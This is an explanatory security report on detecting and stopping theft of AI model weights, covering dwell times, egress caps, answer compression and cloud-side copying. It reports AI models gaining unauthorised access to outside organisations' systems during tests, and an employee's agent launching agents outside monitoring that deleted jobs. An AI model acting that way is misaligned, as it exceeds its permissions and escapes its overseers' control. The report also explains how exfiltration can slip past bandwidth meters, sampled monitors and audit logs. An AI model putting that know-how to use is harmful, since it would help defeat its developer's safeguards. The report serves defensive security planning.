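Dwell time runs from a thief's entry to the discovery of the intrusion. Time to exfiltrate runs from entry until data leaves. In a theft of weights, time to detect runs from the start of the copying until somebody recognises it as theft, and time to contain runs from that recognition until the thief loses access.

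Suppose a thief enters the example lab through a laptop on 1 March, reaches a weight server on 11 March and starts sending out 100 GB a day. The egress detector raises an alarm on 12 March, an analyst works out what it means on 15 March, and the lab shuts the thief out on 17 March. The dwell time is 14 days, and data starts to leave after 10. Detection takes four days from the start of the transfer, and containment takes two more. The thief gets 600 GB, or 30% of the file.

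The lab keeps the rest of its weights because

time to detect + time to contain < file size / transfer rate

If detection and containment together take 10 days, they protect the 2 TB only from a thief who takes less than 200 GB a day, or about 18.5 Mbit/s. A lab that notices the intruder before the copying starts has more time. In the example, an alarm about the laptop on 1 March would have come 10 days before any weights left.

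Containment also has to last. If the thief gets back in by another route a month later and the lab still uses the same model, the thief needs to steal only the remaining 1,400 GB.

The next table shows how much time the lab's detectors leave for a response. The first two rows use the daily total, which the lab calculates at midnight. The last two use CUSUM, tuned to the thief's rate.

| Transfer rate | Time to take 2 TB | Time to first alarm | Time left to respond |
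|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | up to a day | usually none |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | up to about 25 hours | about 19 hours or more |
| 20 GB a day | 100 days | 10 days on average | about 90 days |
| 5 GB a day | 400 days | 75 days on average | about 325 days |

The lab has plenty of time to stop a slow thief, and the main danger is that an analyst dismisses the alarm because most alarms are false. To catch the fastest thief, the lab needs a detector that counts traffic every minute. The theft would add 75 GB in the first minute, over 100 times the lab's average, but an engineer sending 150 GB to a partner over the same link would cause the same jump for two minutes.

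### What incident responders have measured

The best public figures on how long intruders go undetected come from companies that investigate break-ins for others. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for its 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage cases and the same for cases of North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on equipment unable to run ordinary security software, averaged 393 days.

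A thief who spread the copying evenly over those periods could take the example lab's 2 TB at about 143 GB a day for 14 days, 16 GB a day for 122 days, or 5 GB a day for 393 days. The lab's daily detector would almost certainly flag 143 GB a day, but to catch 5 GB a day, the lab would have to add up evidence over many days. It would also need old records to investigate the alarm. Mandiant warns that companies that keep logs for the usual 90 days cannot find out how such long intrusions began.

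Criminals who steal data tend to move much faster. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents from 2025. The median time from entry to confirmed data theft was two days. The fastest quarter of intruders stole data within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes in 2024, and 22% took less than an hour.

CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move beyond the first machine. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the intruder started moving data out within four minutes of entry.

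Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass their access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat minor malware alerts as urgent, though a team with thousands of alerts a day can't do that for all of them.

These figures show how soon a theft can begin, mostly in ordinary company networks, and don't include the time needed to move terabytes of data. Weights that require a second person's approval to access and sit on a separate network segment should take longer to reach.

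### Why the figures may mislead

Investigators can measure dwell time only for intrusions that someone has discovered. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, and companies discover 60 of them after a median of 14 days. If the other 40 all last longer than those 60, the median dwell time for all 100 is longer than that of 50 of the 60 discovered intrusions. Nobody knows how many intrusions go undiscovered, so nobody can correct the published figure.

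Ransomware lowers the median dwell time for a different reason. These attackers want the victim to know about them, and Mandiant found that they revealed the intrusion themselves in 44% of ransomware cases. In those cases, dwell time depends on the attacker's schedule and is little evidence of the defender's skill. A thief who wants to use stolen weights quietly has no reason to reveal the theft.

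Across all of Mandiant's cases, victims discovered 52% of intrusions themselves, outsiders told them about 34%, and attackers announced 14%. Excluding the intrusions that attackers announced, victims discovered about 60% and outsiders reported about 40%. Even well-equipped companies may therefore depend on a tip from outside, which is less likely to come if the thief never sells or publishes what they took.

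The data is also biased in the other direction. Palo Alto Networks says that in each of its cases, the victim's security team had called for help, so an intrusion that a company stopped in ten minutes on its own would not be included.

These biases make changes from year to year hard to interpret. The share of attacker groups engaged in espionage rose from 8% to 16% in Mandiant's data, and Mandiant links the longer median to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Some of the increase in the median could be good news, if companies are getting better at finding long-term intruders.

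### Three speeds and the ageing of a stolen model

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft, the fastest of which leaves no time for a person to intervene. An attacker might, for example, control 10,000 servers and send a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A thief who controlled all 2,000 of the example lab's machines would have to send only 1 GB from each. At 100 Mbit/s per machine, that would take 80 seconds if the lab's outside connection could carry 200 Gbit/s. The lab can stop such a theft only with controls that are already in place.

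Faster investigation helps most against thefts that take days or weeks. Inference verification is meant to make theft take even longer, so that the model is old by the time the thieves finish.

It is uncertain how quickly a stolen model loses value, and nobody seems to have measured it directly. Anthropic's models give a rough illustration. The company was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and had Mythos Preview by April. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as a jump worth several release cycles. By late July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5. Someone who started stealing a 2 TB file at 1 Mbit/s in mid-January would have finished in mid-July, with a model well behind the company's best.

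If a model lost half its commercial value every six months, a thief who took 185 days to steal it would get about half the original value, and one who took 400 days would get about 22%. The actual rate of loss would depend on the thief's alternatives as well as the developer's next release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's second Risk Report, argues that GLM 5.3 is about as capable as Mythos 5 and is available without the same restrictions. If that is right, a competitor would gain little by stealing Mythos 5, however quickly it did so.

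The danger a model poses may last longer than its commercial value. A model that can help someone build a weapon does not become worse at it when a better model comes out, although society's defences may improve. Stolen weights also come without the developer's external safeguards. According to rud.is, Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader blocking classifiers, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5.

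A developer can interrupt a slow theft by deleting the old weights when it releases a new model, which leaves the thief with part of a file and no way to get the rest. But the developer has to delete backups and forgotten copies too.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly AI developers notice unauthorised activity. Cathedral, a security start-up, ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Abdullahi reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) that the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. They did not reach model weights, but according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Washington Post, they did reach meeting notes, salary details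 and staff messages about advanced models.

Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This is encouraging, but the time from the first unauthorised access to the first alarm is not public, so it is impossible to say how close detection came to being too late. The 12 hours may also make the break-in sound easier than it was, since Anthropic said Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into the company's own software before turning to other companies' products. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral followed the rules.

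Detection was much slower in a case involving contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key, then used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights in this case either.

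If "several weeks" means three, containment took about 0.3% of the total time. Cutting containment from 90 minutes to nine would have made almost no difference, but noticing the misuse a week earlier would have shortened it by a third. In three weeks, a thief could take the example lab's weights by copying about 95 GB a day. But the contractors were using the models through an interface, so an egress detector would have had no large transfer to flag.

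For 11 months, a setting on the same contractor platforms switched off both the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests and the logging of anything they would have flagged. A detector that stops working can look just like a quiet network, so Mandiant recommends an alarm for logs that unexpectedly stop.

Other cases involved AI agents that escaped test environments. According to Cyber Daily's *Bots gone wild! Anthopic’s Claude hacked three orgs during capture-the-flag exercise* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an autonomous agent, which then turned out to be one of OpenAI's models. The order of these announcements does not show when OpenAI's own monitoring first detected anything.

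Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misconfigured test environment, run by another company, had given them internet access. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that two of the three affected organisations said they had not previously detected the activity. Anthropic found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. SecurityWeek reports that the scan missed another batch, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that the search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts.

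Thezvi argues that Anthropic's decision to begin its review only after OpenAI's incident weakens its claim that its monitoring would notice misbehaving models. The criticism seems fair for these tests. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitor checked only 0.2% of the traffic where all the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating happened. If the monitor chose requests at random, an agent that made 100 suspicious requests would have an 18% chance of having at least one checked, and about 350 requests would raise that chance to 50%. Servers that hold weights may have much closer monitoring than test transcripts.

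In another case that rud.is describes, an employee's agent started other agents outside Anthropic's monitoring, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. One of them deleted many jobs, and people found out because the jobs had disappeared. Copying a weight file would not have left such an obvious sign.

### Blocking without waiting for a person

A company can remove most of the response time by letting software cut off a suspicious transfer. Suppose the example lab counts traffic every minute and blocks a transfer within 10 seconds of an alarm. A thief sending data at 10 Gbit/s would get about 88 GB, or 4% of the file. If an analyst needed half an hour to respond, the thief would get the whole file.

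Palo Alto Networks recommends explicitly authorizing software to isolate machines and revoke stolen credentials, because the fastest thefts take about an hour. The company sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation. There seems to be little public evidence about how often automatic blocking interrupts legitimate work.

Each false alarm then causes an outage, so the decision depends on the cost of an outage as well as the chance that an alarm is real. If p is that chance, L the loss that blocking would prevent and C the cost of an unnecessary outage, blocking is worthwhile when

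p × L > (1 − p) × C

The example lab's machine detector has a precision of 0.045%, so blocking pays only if L is at least about 2,200 times C. If isolating one of many machines that answer customers costs $100, blocking pays if it prevents a loss of more than about $220,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. But if stopping a machine halts a training run at a cost of $1 million, the loss would have to exceed about $2.2 billion.

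The machine detector also raises two false alarms a day. On the serving cluster, each would take one of the 2,000 machines offline for a while. If all 2,000 machines were working on one training run, and each false alarm stopped the run for an hour, the run would lose 8% of its time.

Blocking all outbound traffic also cuts off customers. The lab could instead hold only the suspicious transfer for half an hour while an analyst checks it, which would be a small nuisance for an engineer with a legitimate upload. This works if the lab can separate the transfer from its other traffic, which is much harder when a thief hides the weights in answers to customers.

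Automatic blocking also lets attackers cause outages by setting off alarms on purpose. After several needless outages, staff may turn the system off or add broad exceptions. An outage could also be part of a theft, as in RAND's example of the sabotaged service.

### Does AI help the thief or the defender?

The clearest evidence that AI speeds up attackers comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. At one software company, criminals using Claude went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. In another break-in, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, so criminals can steal data on the scale of model weights.

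AI can also shorten the useful life of a defence. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This is a serious problem for signature detection. But rebuilding malware does not change how many bytes it must send to steal a model's weights, so traffic volume and behaviour become more valuable clues.

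Anthropic says these are its most notable cases, not typical ones, and no record shows how long the same attackers would have taken without AI. Palo Alto Networks cut the time to data theft to 25 minutes in a simulated AI-assisted attack, but a simulation doesn't show how common such speed is. Mandiant concluded that human and organisational failures still caused the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025, and it did not regard that year's breaches as a direct result of AI. Evidence from 2026, such as Cathedral's agents, suggests that AI has played a larger role since then. Hiner, in the newsletter The Deep View, also cites a later CrowdStrike finding that attackers now go after 88% of known flaws within two days.

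Defenders gain speed as well, particularly in investigations. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read what people had written in about 133 million exchanges, to look for misuse during the 11 months without filters. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff read the 62 that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. People could not have read all of those exchanges, but the search came months after many of them. A developer that searched for weight theft that late could only discover that its weights had already been stolen.

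AI agents that investigate alarms as they arrive are more useful for catching a theft before it is complete, because they can reduce the wait for an analyst from hours to minutes. But they can't investigate an intrusion that raises no alarm, which was the main problem in the contractor case.

AI also shortens some parts of a theft much more than others. An agent can find a way in and move between machines faster than a person can, but sending 2 TB over an 18.5 Mbit/s connection takes 10 days for either. As attackers get faster at everything else, the transfer makes up more of the time a defender has to respond, so limits on outbound bandwidth become more valuable.

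## Fixed limits on outbound bandwidth compared with learned detection

An egress cap, an enforced limit on how much data can leave an environment in a given time, doesn't depend on learning what normal activity looks like. If a link lets through at most 100 GB a day, even a thief who controls every server behind it can take only that much, however well they disguise the traffic. Most companies can't protect their secrets this way, because stolen emails or source code would fit under any cap that allows ordinary work. Model weights are an exception because the files are so large.

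Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 for capping AI developers' uploads. In the strongest version of his proposal, the cap is high enough for the answers sent to customers but too low for a thief to get the weights out over the network, even if the thief has taken over all the servers that produce those answers.

### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

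1. Every route out of the servers passes through a link with a meter on it.
2. The meter keeps working even if a thief controls the servers.
3. The weights are much larger than everything the servers legitimately send out over the period that matters.
4. The thief cannot shrink the file enough to make up the difference.

If they are all true, the theft fails whether or not anybody notices it.

A single building with one outside connection comes closest to having every route metered, but large developers use many sites. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it served Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each would need its own limit. Suppose the example lab served its model from four sites and gave each a quarter of a total cap of 1.1 TB a day. A thief who controlled one site would need just over a week to send out 2 TB, but one who controlled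 all four could take a different quarter of the file from each and finish in under two days. New sites also keep opening. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says weights are getting harder to protect partly because new computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security. Some routes also avoid the metered link, such as copying within a cloud provider's own systems.

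The meter also has to be outside the machines it limits. If a server enforces its own limit in software, a thief who takes over the server can switch the limit off. A separate device on the cable avoids this weakness. Because it only counts bytes, it can be much simpler than a server and have fewer flaws to exploit. But somebody must be able to raise the limit when the business grows, and a thief who takes over that person's account may be able to raise it too. The developer could require a second person's approval for changes, or require staff to make them at the device itself.

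Greenblatt was least sure about the ratio of legitimate output to the size of the weights. He reasoned that a developer would not sell vastly more tokens from its best model than it had trained the model on, because at some point the money would be better spent training a better model. He imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. If the developer could compress the books to 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic, they would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

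Bandwidth caps look less promising for today's busiest services, where a cap sized for uncompressed text can only delay a theft. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, OpenAI was sending out 600 GB a day, equivalent to a 2 TB file every three or four days, though the text came from several models. The example lab sends out 365 TB a year, enough for more than 180 copies of its weights.

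Greenblatt later became somewhat more doubtful because developers, particularly OpenAI, had started releasing smaller models. Developers have a further incentive to keep models small when the models reason at length before answering, since a smaller model makes that reasoning cheaper. He didn't consider this decisive, because customers usually don't need to receive the reasoning, so the developer sends less data per unit of computing. Anthropic's 2026 reference to "multi-terabyte" weights also suggests that the largest models have not become small.

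Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights before stealing them can make the theft much faster. A developer should therefore base its cap on outbound bandwidth on the smallest version that a thief would still want.

Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could relatively cheaply force a thief to get past the data centre's physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful layer of defence. These were personal guesses, and he said he was not a security expert. He also pointed out that an upload cap doesn't stop an intruder from running the model inside the data centre without the usual monitoring, although he thought this was probably much less harmful than losing the weights.

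### A cap for the example lab

The example lab sends out 1,000 GB on an average day, so a daily cap of 1,100 GB would leave 100 GB, or 10%, to spare. A thief would need 1.8 days to take 2 TB using the whole cap, or 20 days using only the spare 100 GB.

The faster theft leaves no bandwidth for answers, so the lab would find out from its customers within minutes. Between the two extremes, each additional 100 GB a day that the thief takes blocks about a tenth of the answers. At 200 GB a day, for instance, one customer request in ten fails for the ten days the theft lasts. This is why Greenblatt thought that even a cap too high to rule out theft would be a serious obstacle.

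The way the lab counts traffic also affects how long a theft takes. If the lab allows 1,100 GB per calendar day and resets the count at midnight, a thief with a 10 Gbit/s connection can use up the day's allowance in 15 minutes and take the other 900 GB just after the following midnight. The theft then lasts about 24 hours instead of 1.8 days. A limit on every rolling 24-hour period avoids this. A second, per-minute limit would also stop the burst, but the lab would have to set it high enough for the busiest minute of the day.

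The cap may also disrupt ordinary business. The lab sends out 1,060 GB on a typical weekday, only 40 GB below the cap. With a standard deviation of 20 GB, legitimate traffic would reach the cap on about 2.3% of weekdays, or six days a year, delaying some customers. Separate caps of 1,160 GB for weekdays and 950 GB for weekends would almost eliminate these delays. Spare capacity would still average 100 GB a day, so the slower theft would still take 20 days.

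### Compressing the answers

To lower the cap much further, the lab has to compress its answers. Greenblatt proposed doing this with a weaker model, whose theft the lab could tolerate, running on both sides of the meter. The weaker model predicts each token from the text before it. Arithmetic coding then stores the token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. A token with a probability of 90% takes up 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes up 10. The server outside the meter runs the same weaker model, so it makes the same predictions and can recover the exact text.

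If the answers became ten times smaller, the lab could lower its cap from 1,100 GB to 110 GB. The theft would then take 18 days if the thief displaced all the answers, and 200 days if they used only the spare capacity.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far chatbot answers can be compressed. They first tested lossless compression, which preserves every word, on real conversations between people and chatbots. Using predictions from Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, they compressed the text to 18% of its original size. They then trained adapters, small add-ons that specialise the model in a topic such as programming or creative writing. With the right adapter, the text shrank to 9%. When software chose the adapter from the customer's question alone, it picked the right one only 55% of the time, but the text still shrank to 10%. A second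 collection of conversations gave similar results.

These percentages understate how much the text shrinks compared with plain text. Rinberg and colleagues count each uncompressed token as the number of bits needed to pick it from the vocabulary, about 15 for Mistral-7B, but a token of plain text takes up about 32 bits. On this measure gzip scores only 77%, though it usually shrinks ordinary text to about a third of its size. A result of 10% means about 1.5 bits per token, or roughly a twentieth of plain text. That is still 15 times what Greenblatt assumed. At that rate, his 8 billion books would take up 150 TB, more than the 100 TB of weights.

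Lossless compression works only if both copies of the weaker model make exactly the same predictions, and a tiny rounding difference between two servers can garble the rest of an answer. The lab could test each answer before sending it and use plain text when decoding fails, but this would soon use up the cap. If 5% of answers went out as plain text, they would take up 50 GB a day, more than all the other answers combined. The lab would also have to run the weaker model on both sides for every answer.

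Answers can shrink further if the model can reword them. On math competition problems, asking the model to rewrite its solution as briefly as possible reduced the size to 3.9%, compared with 7.3% for the original wording. Generating ten short versions and sending the most compressible one reduced it to 3.4%. Choosing answers for their compressibility hardly affected their accuracy, but the researchers did not test whether the short versions were as clear or as useful for teaching, and a summary would not suit a customer who asked for an essay.

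The most extreme way to reduce outbound data is still experimental. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. A stronger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. The questions don't have to be sent, because the protected servers can run their own copy of Haiku to generate them. Only ten bits, one per answer, leave the servers, which is between 0.06% and 0.37% of the size of a full response.

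On easier benchmarks, this method recovered 23–72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not. On harder ones, it recovered 7–38%. Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. On the competition problems, it did slightly better when it answered its own questions. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which it would not have in a real service. The method is therefore far from a replacement for sending the answer.

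The next table applies these results to the example lab's 500 million answers a day, with a cap 10% above legitimate traffic in each case.

| What crosses the meter | Legitimate traffic a day | Theft using the whole cap | Theft using only spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1,000 GB | 1.8 days | 20 days |
| Text at a tenth of its size | 100 GB | 18 days | 200 days |
| Lossless compression, as measured | 47 GB | 39 days | 14 months |
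| Short rewrites (experimental) | 18 GB | 99 days | 3 years |
| Ten yes-or-no answers (experimental) | 0.6 GB | 8 years | 88 years |

The table assumes that the lab's answers compress as well as those in the tests and that it sends out nothing else. A lab that also sends out images, audio or software updates would need a higher cap. Weights hidden inside answers count towards the cap like any other data, although inference verification could limit them to a lower rate.

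### What developers and a draft standard say

Anthropic's bandwidth controls, which it first described publicly in May 2025, combine elements of a cap and a detector. They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and when security systems detect unusual bandwidth use, they can block the suspicious traffic. Anthropic considered the controls more experimental than its other measures, many of which follow established practice. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. It also saw the work as preparation for moving weights to air-gapped networks, if that became necessary.

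By February 2026, Anthropic listed the controls first among ten notable protections for weights and no longer called them "preliminary". It said they made large thefts slower and easier to detect. Neither this description nor the earlier one gives the limit in bytes per day, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. In April, Anthropic rated its weight security, combined with other blocking measures and monitoring, as only a "weak mitigating factor" against a model that tried to copy itself out. The August report still lists the bandwidth limits, but rud.is notes that the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

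The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for something closer to Greenblatt's strong version. It describes what a developer would need to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of an air-gapped network that run only approved software. Hardware at the boundary would limit the outbound data rate, so that theft would fail "even if attempts go undetected". The developer would set the limit based on the model's size and the expected attackers.

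The draft explicitly assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls if they are not. That assumption is more plausible here than for a public chatbot, because the main intended user is a company whose models do its own AI research. Such a company could remove the models' reasoning from their answers, send out summaries of results, and keep systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. If each of the example lab's 400 researchers needed 10 MB of results a day, they would need 4 GB a day in total. With a cap of 5 GB a day, a thief would need 400 days to take the weights, even if the theft used the entire cap and left nothing for the researchers.

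A fixed bandwidth limit seriously restricts training. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and transfers above the limit must be made on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule, and list this as an open question.

OpenAI's 2024 description of its research environment mentions an allow-list for outbound traffic, which restricts where data can go but not how much can leave. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of information security and former security chiefs from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, among others, for their contributions. The draft states that these acknowledgments don't imply endorsement, and they are not evidence that OpenAI or Google has installed bandwidth limits.

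### How caps and detectors differ

The table compares a simple cap with a learned detector that monitors the same link.

| | Egress cap | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A firm maximum for data leaving by that link | A chance of an alarm, which depends on the thief's speed |
| False alarms | None, unless the lab treats reaching the cap as an alarm | Some, and most alarms are false when thefts are rare |
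| Blocked legitimate work | Delays anything above the limit | None, unless it blocks traffic automatically |
| Upkeep | Staff must raise the limit as traffic grows | Retraining follows growth, but may also absorb a slow theft |
| Exceptions | A thief can use an exempt route at full speed | A thief can use an exempt account or destination unobserved |
| Misconfiguration | The limit may be missing although traffic looks normal | Alarms may stop, which looks like a quiet network |

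The cap has a larger advantage in upkeep than it might appear to. If the example lab's traffic grows by 2% a month, the spare 10% is used up in about five months, and somebody has to approve a new limit. This is a nuisance, but it gives the lab an occasion to ask why traffic has grown. That advantage is lost if the lab simply adds 10% to its recent average. If a thief had been taking 50 GB a day, the average would include the stolen data, and the new cap of 1,155 GB would leave the thief 155 GB a day. The lab should instead calculate the limit from the number of answers it has sent to customers.

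Exceptions weaken a cap more than they weaken a detector. When an engineer needs to send 150 GB to a partner, the lab can raise the limit for one day, which gives a thief little extra capacity. But if the lab permanently exempts a 1 Gbit/s backup link, a thief who finds it can send out 2 TB in about four and a half hours, despite the cap on the main link. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its security controls among the work it still had to do.

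A missing limit is hard to notice in normal use, because legitimate traffic flows just as well without it. As thezvi points out, Anthropic discovered that its models had accidentally had internet access during tests only when it reviewed past runs. Limits are much easier to test than detectors. The lab can send random data over each route at a rate above the limit and check whether the meter holds it back. Because the meter should behave the same way every time, one attempt per route is strong evidence of whether it works, whereas testing a detector takes a long series of staged thefts. The lab should repeat the test after every network change.

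### Using a cap and a detector together

The two methods make up for each other's weaknesses. A cap turns a theft that could finish in minutes into one that takes days or months, and a detector gives the lab a chance to notice the theft in that time. To stop the theft before it finishes, the lab must detect and contain it in less time than the transfer takes, which is the file size divided by the cap.

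If the lab took as long to detect a thief as Mandiant's median dwell times, the cap would have to be below about 143 GB a day for intrusions in general and 16 GB a day for espionage. The higher limit is too low for the example lab to serve its customers in plain text, but high enough if it compresses its answers tenfold. The lower limit is too low even for the short rewrites. These figures are cautious because they assume that the thief can use the whole cap without anyone noticing the missing answers.

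A thief who wants to avoid disrupting the service has to stay within the spare capacity. If the thief takes 100 GB a day, the lab's daily detector, which is set to alert at 60 GB above the expected total, has about a 98% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. An alarm that day leaves 19 days to investigate. If the analyst wrongly dismisses the alarm, the cap still prevents the thief from speeding up. Thiergart and colleagues also combine the methods, adding traffic analysis and monitoring for hidden messages to the hardware limit.

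Setting up a cap can also improve detection. Anthropic says that its controls forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which helped its detection and response work. Compression also helps because it reduces both traffic and its normal variation. If compression cut the example lab's standard deviation to 2 GB, as a narrow allow-list might, a thief taking 5 GB a day would have about a 2.5% chance of getting through the first ten days without an alarm. The thief could slow down to 1 GB a day, but would then need almost five and a half years to take the whole file.

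## Copying weights inside the cloud provider's own systems

An egress cap limits only the data that crosses the connection it meters. If the example lab keeps its weights with a cloud provider, a thief may be able to copy them into another customer's account without sending them across that connection.

### Network traffic and control-plane requests

Cloud customers manage their resources through the control plane, the provider's interface for creating, copying and sharing them. Amazon Web Services' *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes changing permissions and setting up logging among its examples of control-plane operations. Reading a file from storage is a data-plane operation. A control-plane request is short no matter how much data it affects.

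Suppose a thief has taken over the cloud account of an engineer at the example lab. If the thief downloads the 2 TB of weights through the lab's network, the egress meter counts all of it. The thief could instead tell the provider to share a copy of the disk with an account the thief controls. The provider's storage systems then copy the data over the provider's own network, and the lab's meter counts only the short request.

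The copy can also be fast. Speeds vary by provider and service, but copying the weights would take about 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and less than three at 100 Gbit/s. The thief can then download them from the second account over several months. The lab can't measure traffic from that account, so a slow download no longer gives it more time to notice the theft.

### How data moves between accounts

*Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), an entry in the public MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, warns that defenders who look for large transfers out of the cloud may not be watching for transfers to another account with the same provider.

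One method uses a snapshot, a copy of a disk at one moment that companies normally keep as a backup. The owner can share a snapshot with another account, which can then make its own copy. A thief can also copy files directly to storage in an outside account, or set up replication, which automatically copies files to a second location. Replication could keep sending the thief new checkpoints as the lab saves them.

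The third method is a temporary access link, a web address that contains a signed permission to use some of the owner's storage. Anyone who has the address can use it until it expires. The data may leave the provider's network, but it goes straight from the storage service to whoever has the link, bypassing the lab's gateway.

The MITRE ATT&CK entry, last revised in October 2025, describes real cases of such thefts, though none involves model weights. In one, intruders made backups of a victim's cloud machines and moved them to separate accounts. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense traces this case to a July 2018 US indictment concerning the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The entry also names three hacking groups. Storm-0501 used a Microsoft copying tool to move victims' data to its own infrastructure. INC Ransom and RedCurl used software for the file-storage service Mega.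 Uploads to Mega from a company's own network would still pass through its egress meter, so these two cases are weaker evidence that copying can bypass such a meter.

### Which requests leave a record

The provider has to check whether each request is allowed, so it can also record who made the request, when, from where and for what. These audit logs are the main evidence of a copy that stays inside the cloud. But customers do not get all of them automatically. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* explains that CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, records management events by default but not data events, which cost extra according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* describes a similar division. For Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the table relies on *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a 2023 investigation by the cloud security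 company Wiz.

| Provider and action | Does the customer get a record by default? |
|---|---|
| AWS: create a snapshot or set up replication | Yes |
| AWS: read a stored file, or read a snapshot block by block | No |
| Google Cloud: change who may use a storage bucket (a container for files) | Yes, and the customer can't turn it off |
| Google Cloud: read or copy a stored file | No |
| Azure: create an account-level access link | No, and no setting provides one |
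| Azure: use such a link | No, the customer must turn on logging for each storage account |

With the default settings on AWS, the example lab could see that someone had created a snapshot but not that someone had read individual weight files. On Google Cloud, the detailed logs can show which bucket received a copied file. But even with every log turned on, Google Cloud's audit logs don't track access to files that the customer has made public.

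Cost is one reason to leave the detailed logs off. If the lab stored its weights as 400 files, and each of its 2,000 machines loaded every file once a day, normal use alone would generate 800,000 read records a day. AWS lets customers choose which resources to log, so the lab could pay to log only the weight files.

### Detecting one unusual request

GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, uses machine learning to look for suspicious requests in these records. According to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, one of its alarms covers control-plane requests that thieves use to collect data, such as creating a snapshot or setting up replication. The model evaluates every request in the customer's account, using factors such as who made it, from where, and the operation requested. The alarm's details list the factors that were unusual for that user.

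AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types* describes a second alarm, which covers access to files in S3, AWS's main storage service. It compares the requests from each user or program with that identity's own baseline, and also tracks the bucket and number of requests involved. It might flag an account that uses S3 for the first time or from a new location. The alarm works only if S3 Protection is turned on. This is the default for new GuardDuty customers, but an account that joins an existing organisation follows the organisation's settings.

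A thief who shares a snapshot may need only one or two requests, so CUSUM can't add up evidence over many days as it can when a thief sends 5 GB a day over the network. The size of the weights doesn't help detection either, because sharing a 2 TB snapshot produces the same log entry as sharing a 2 GB one.

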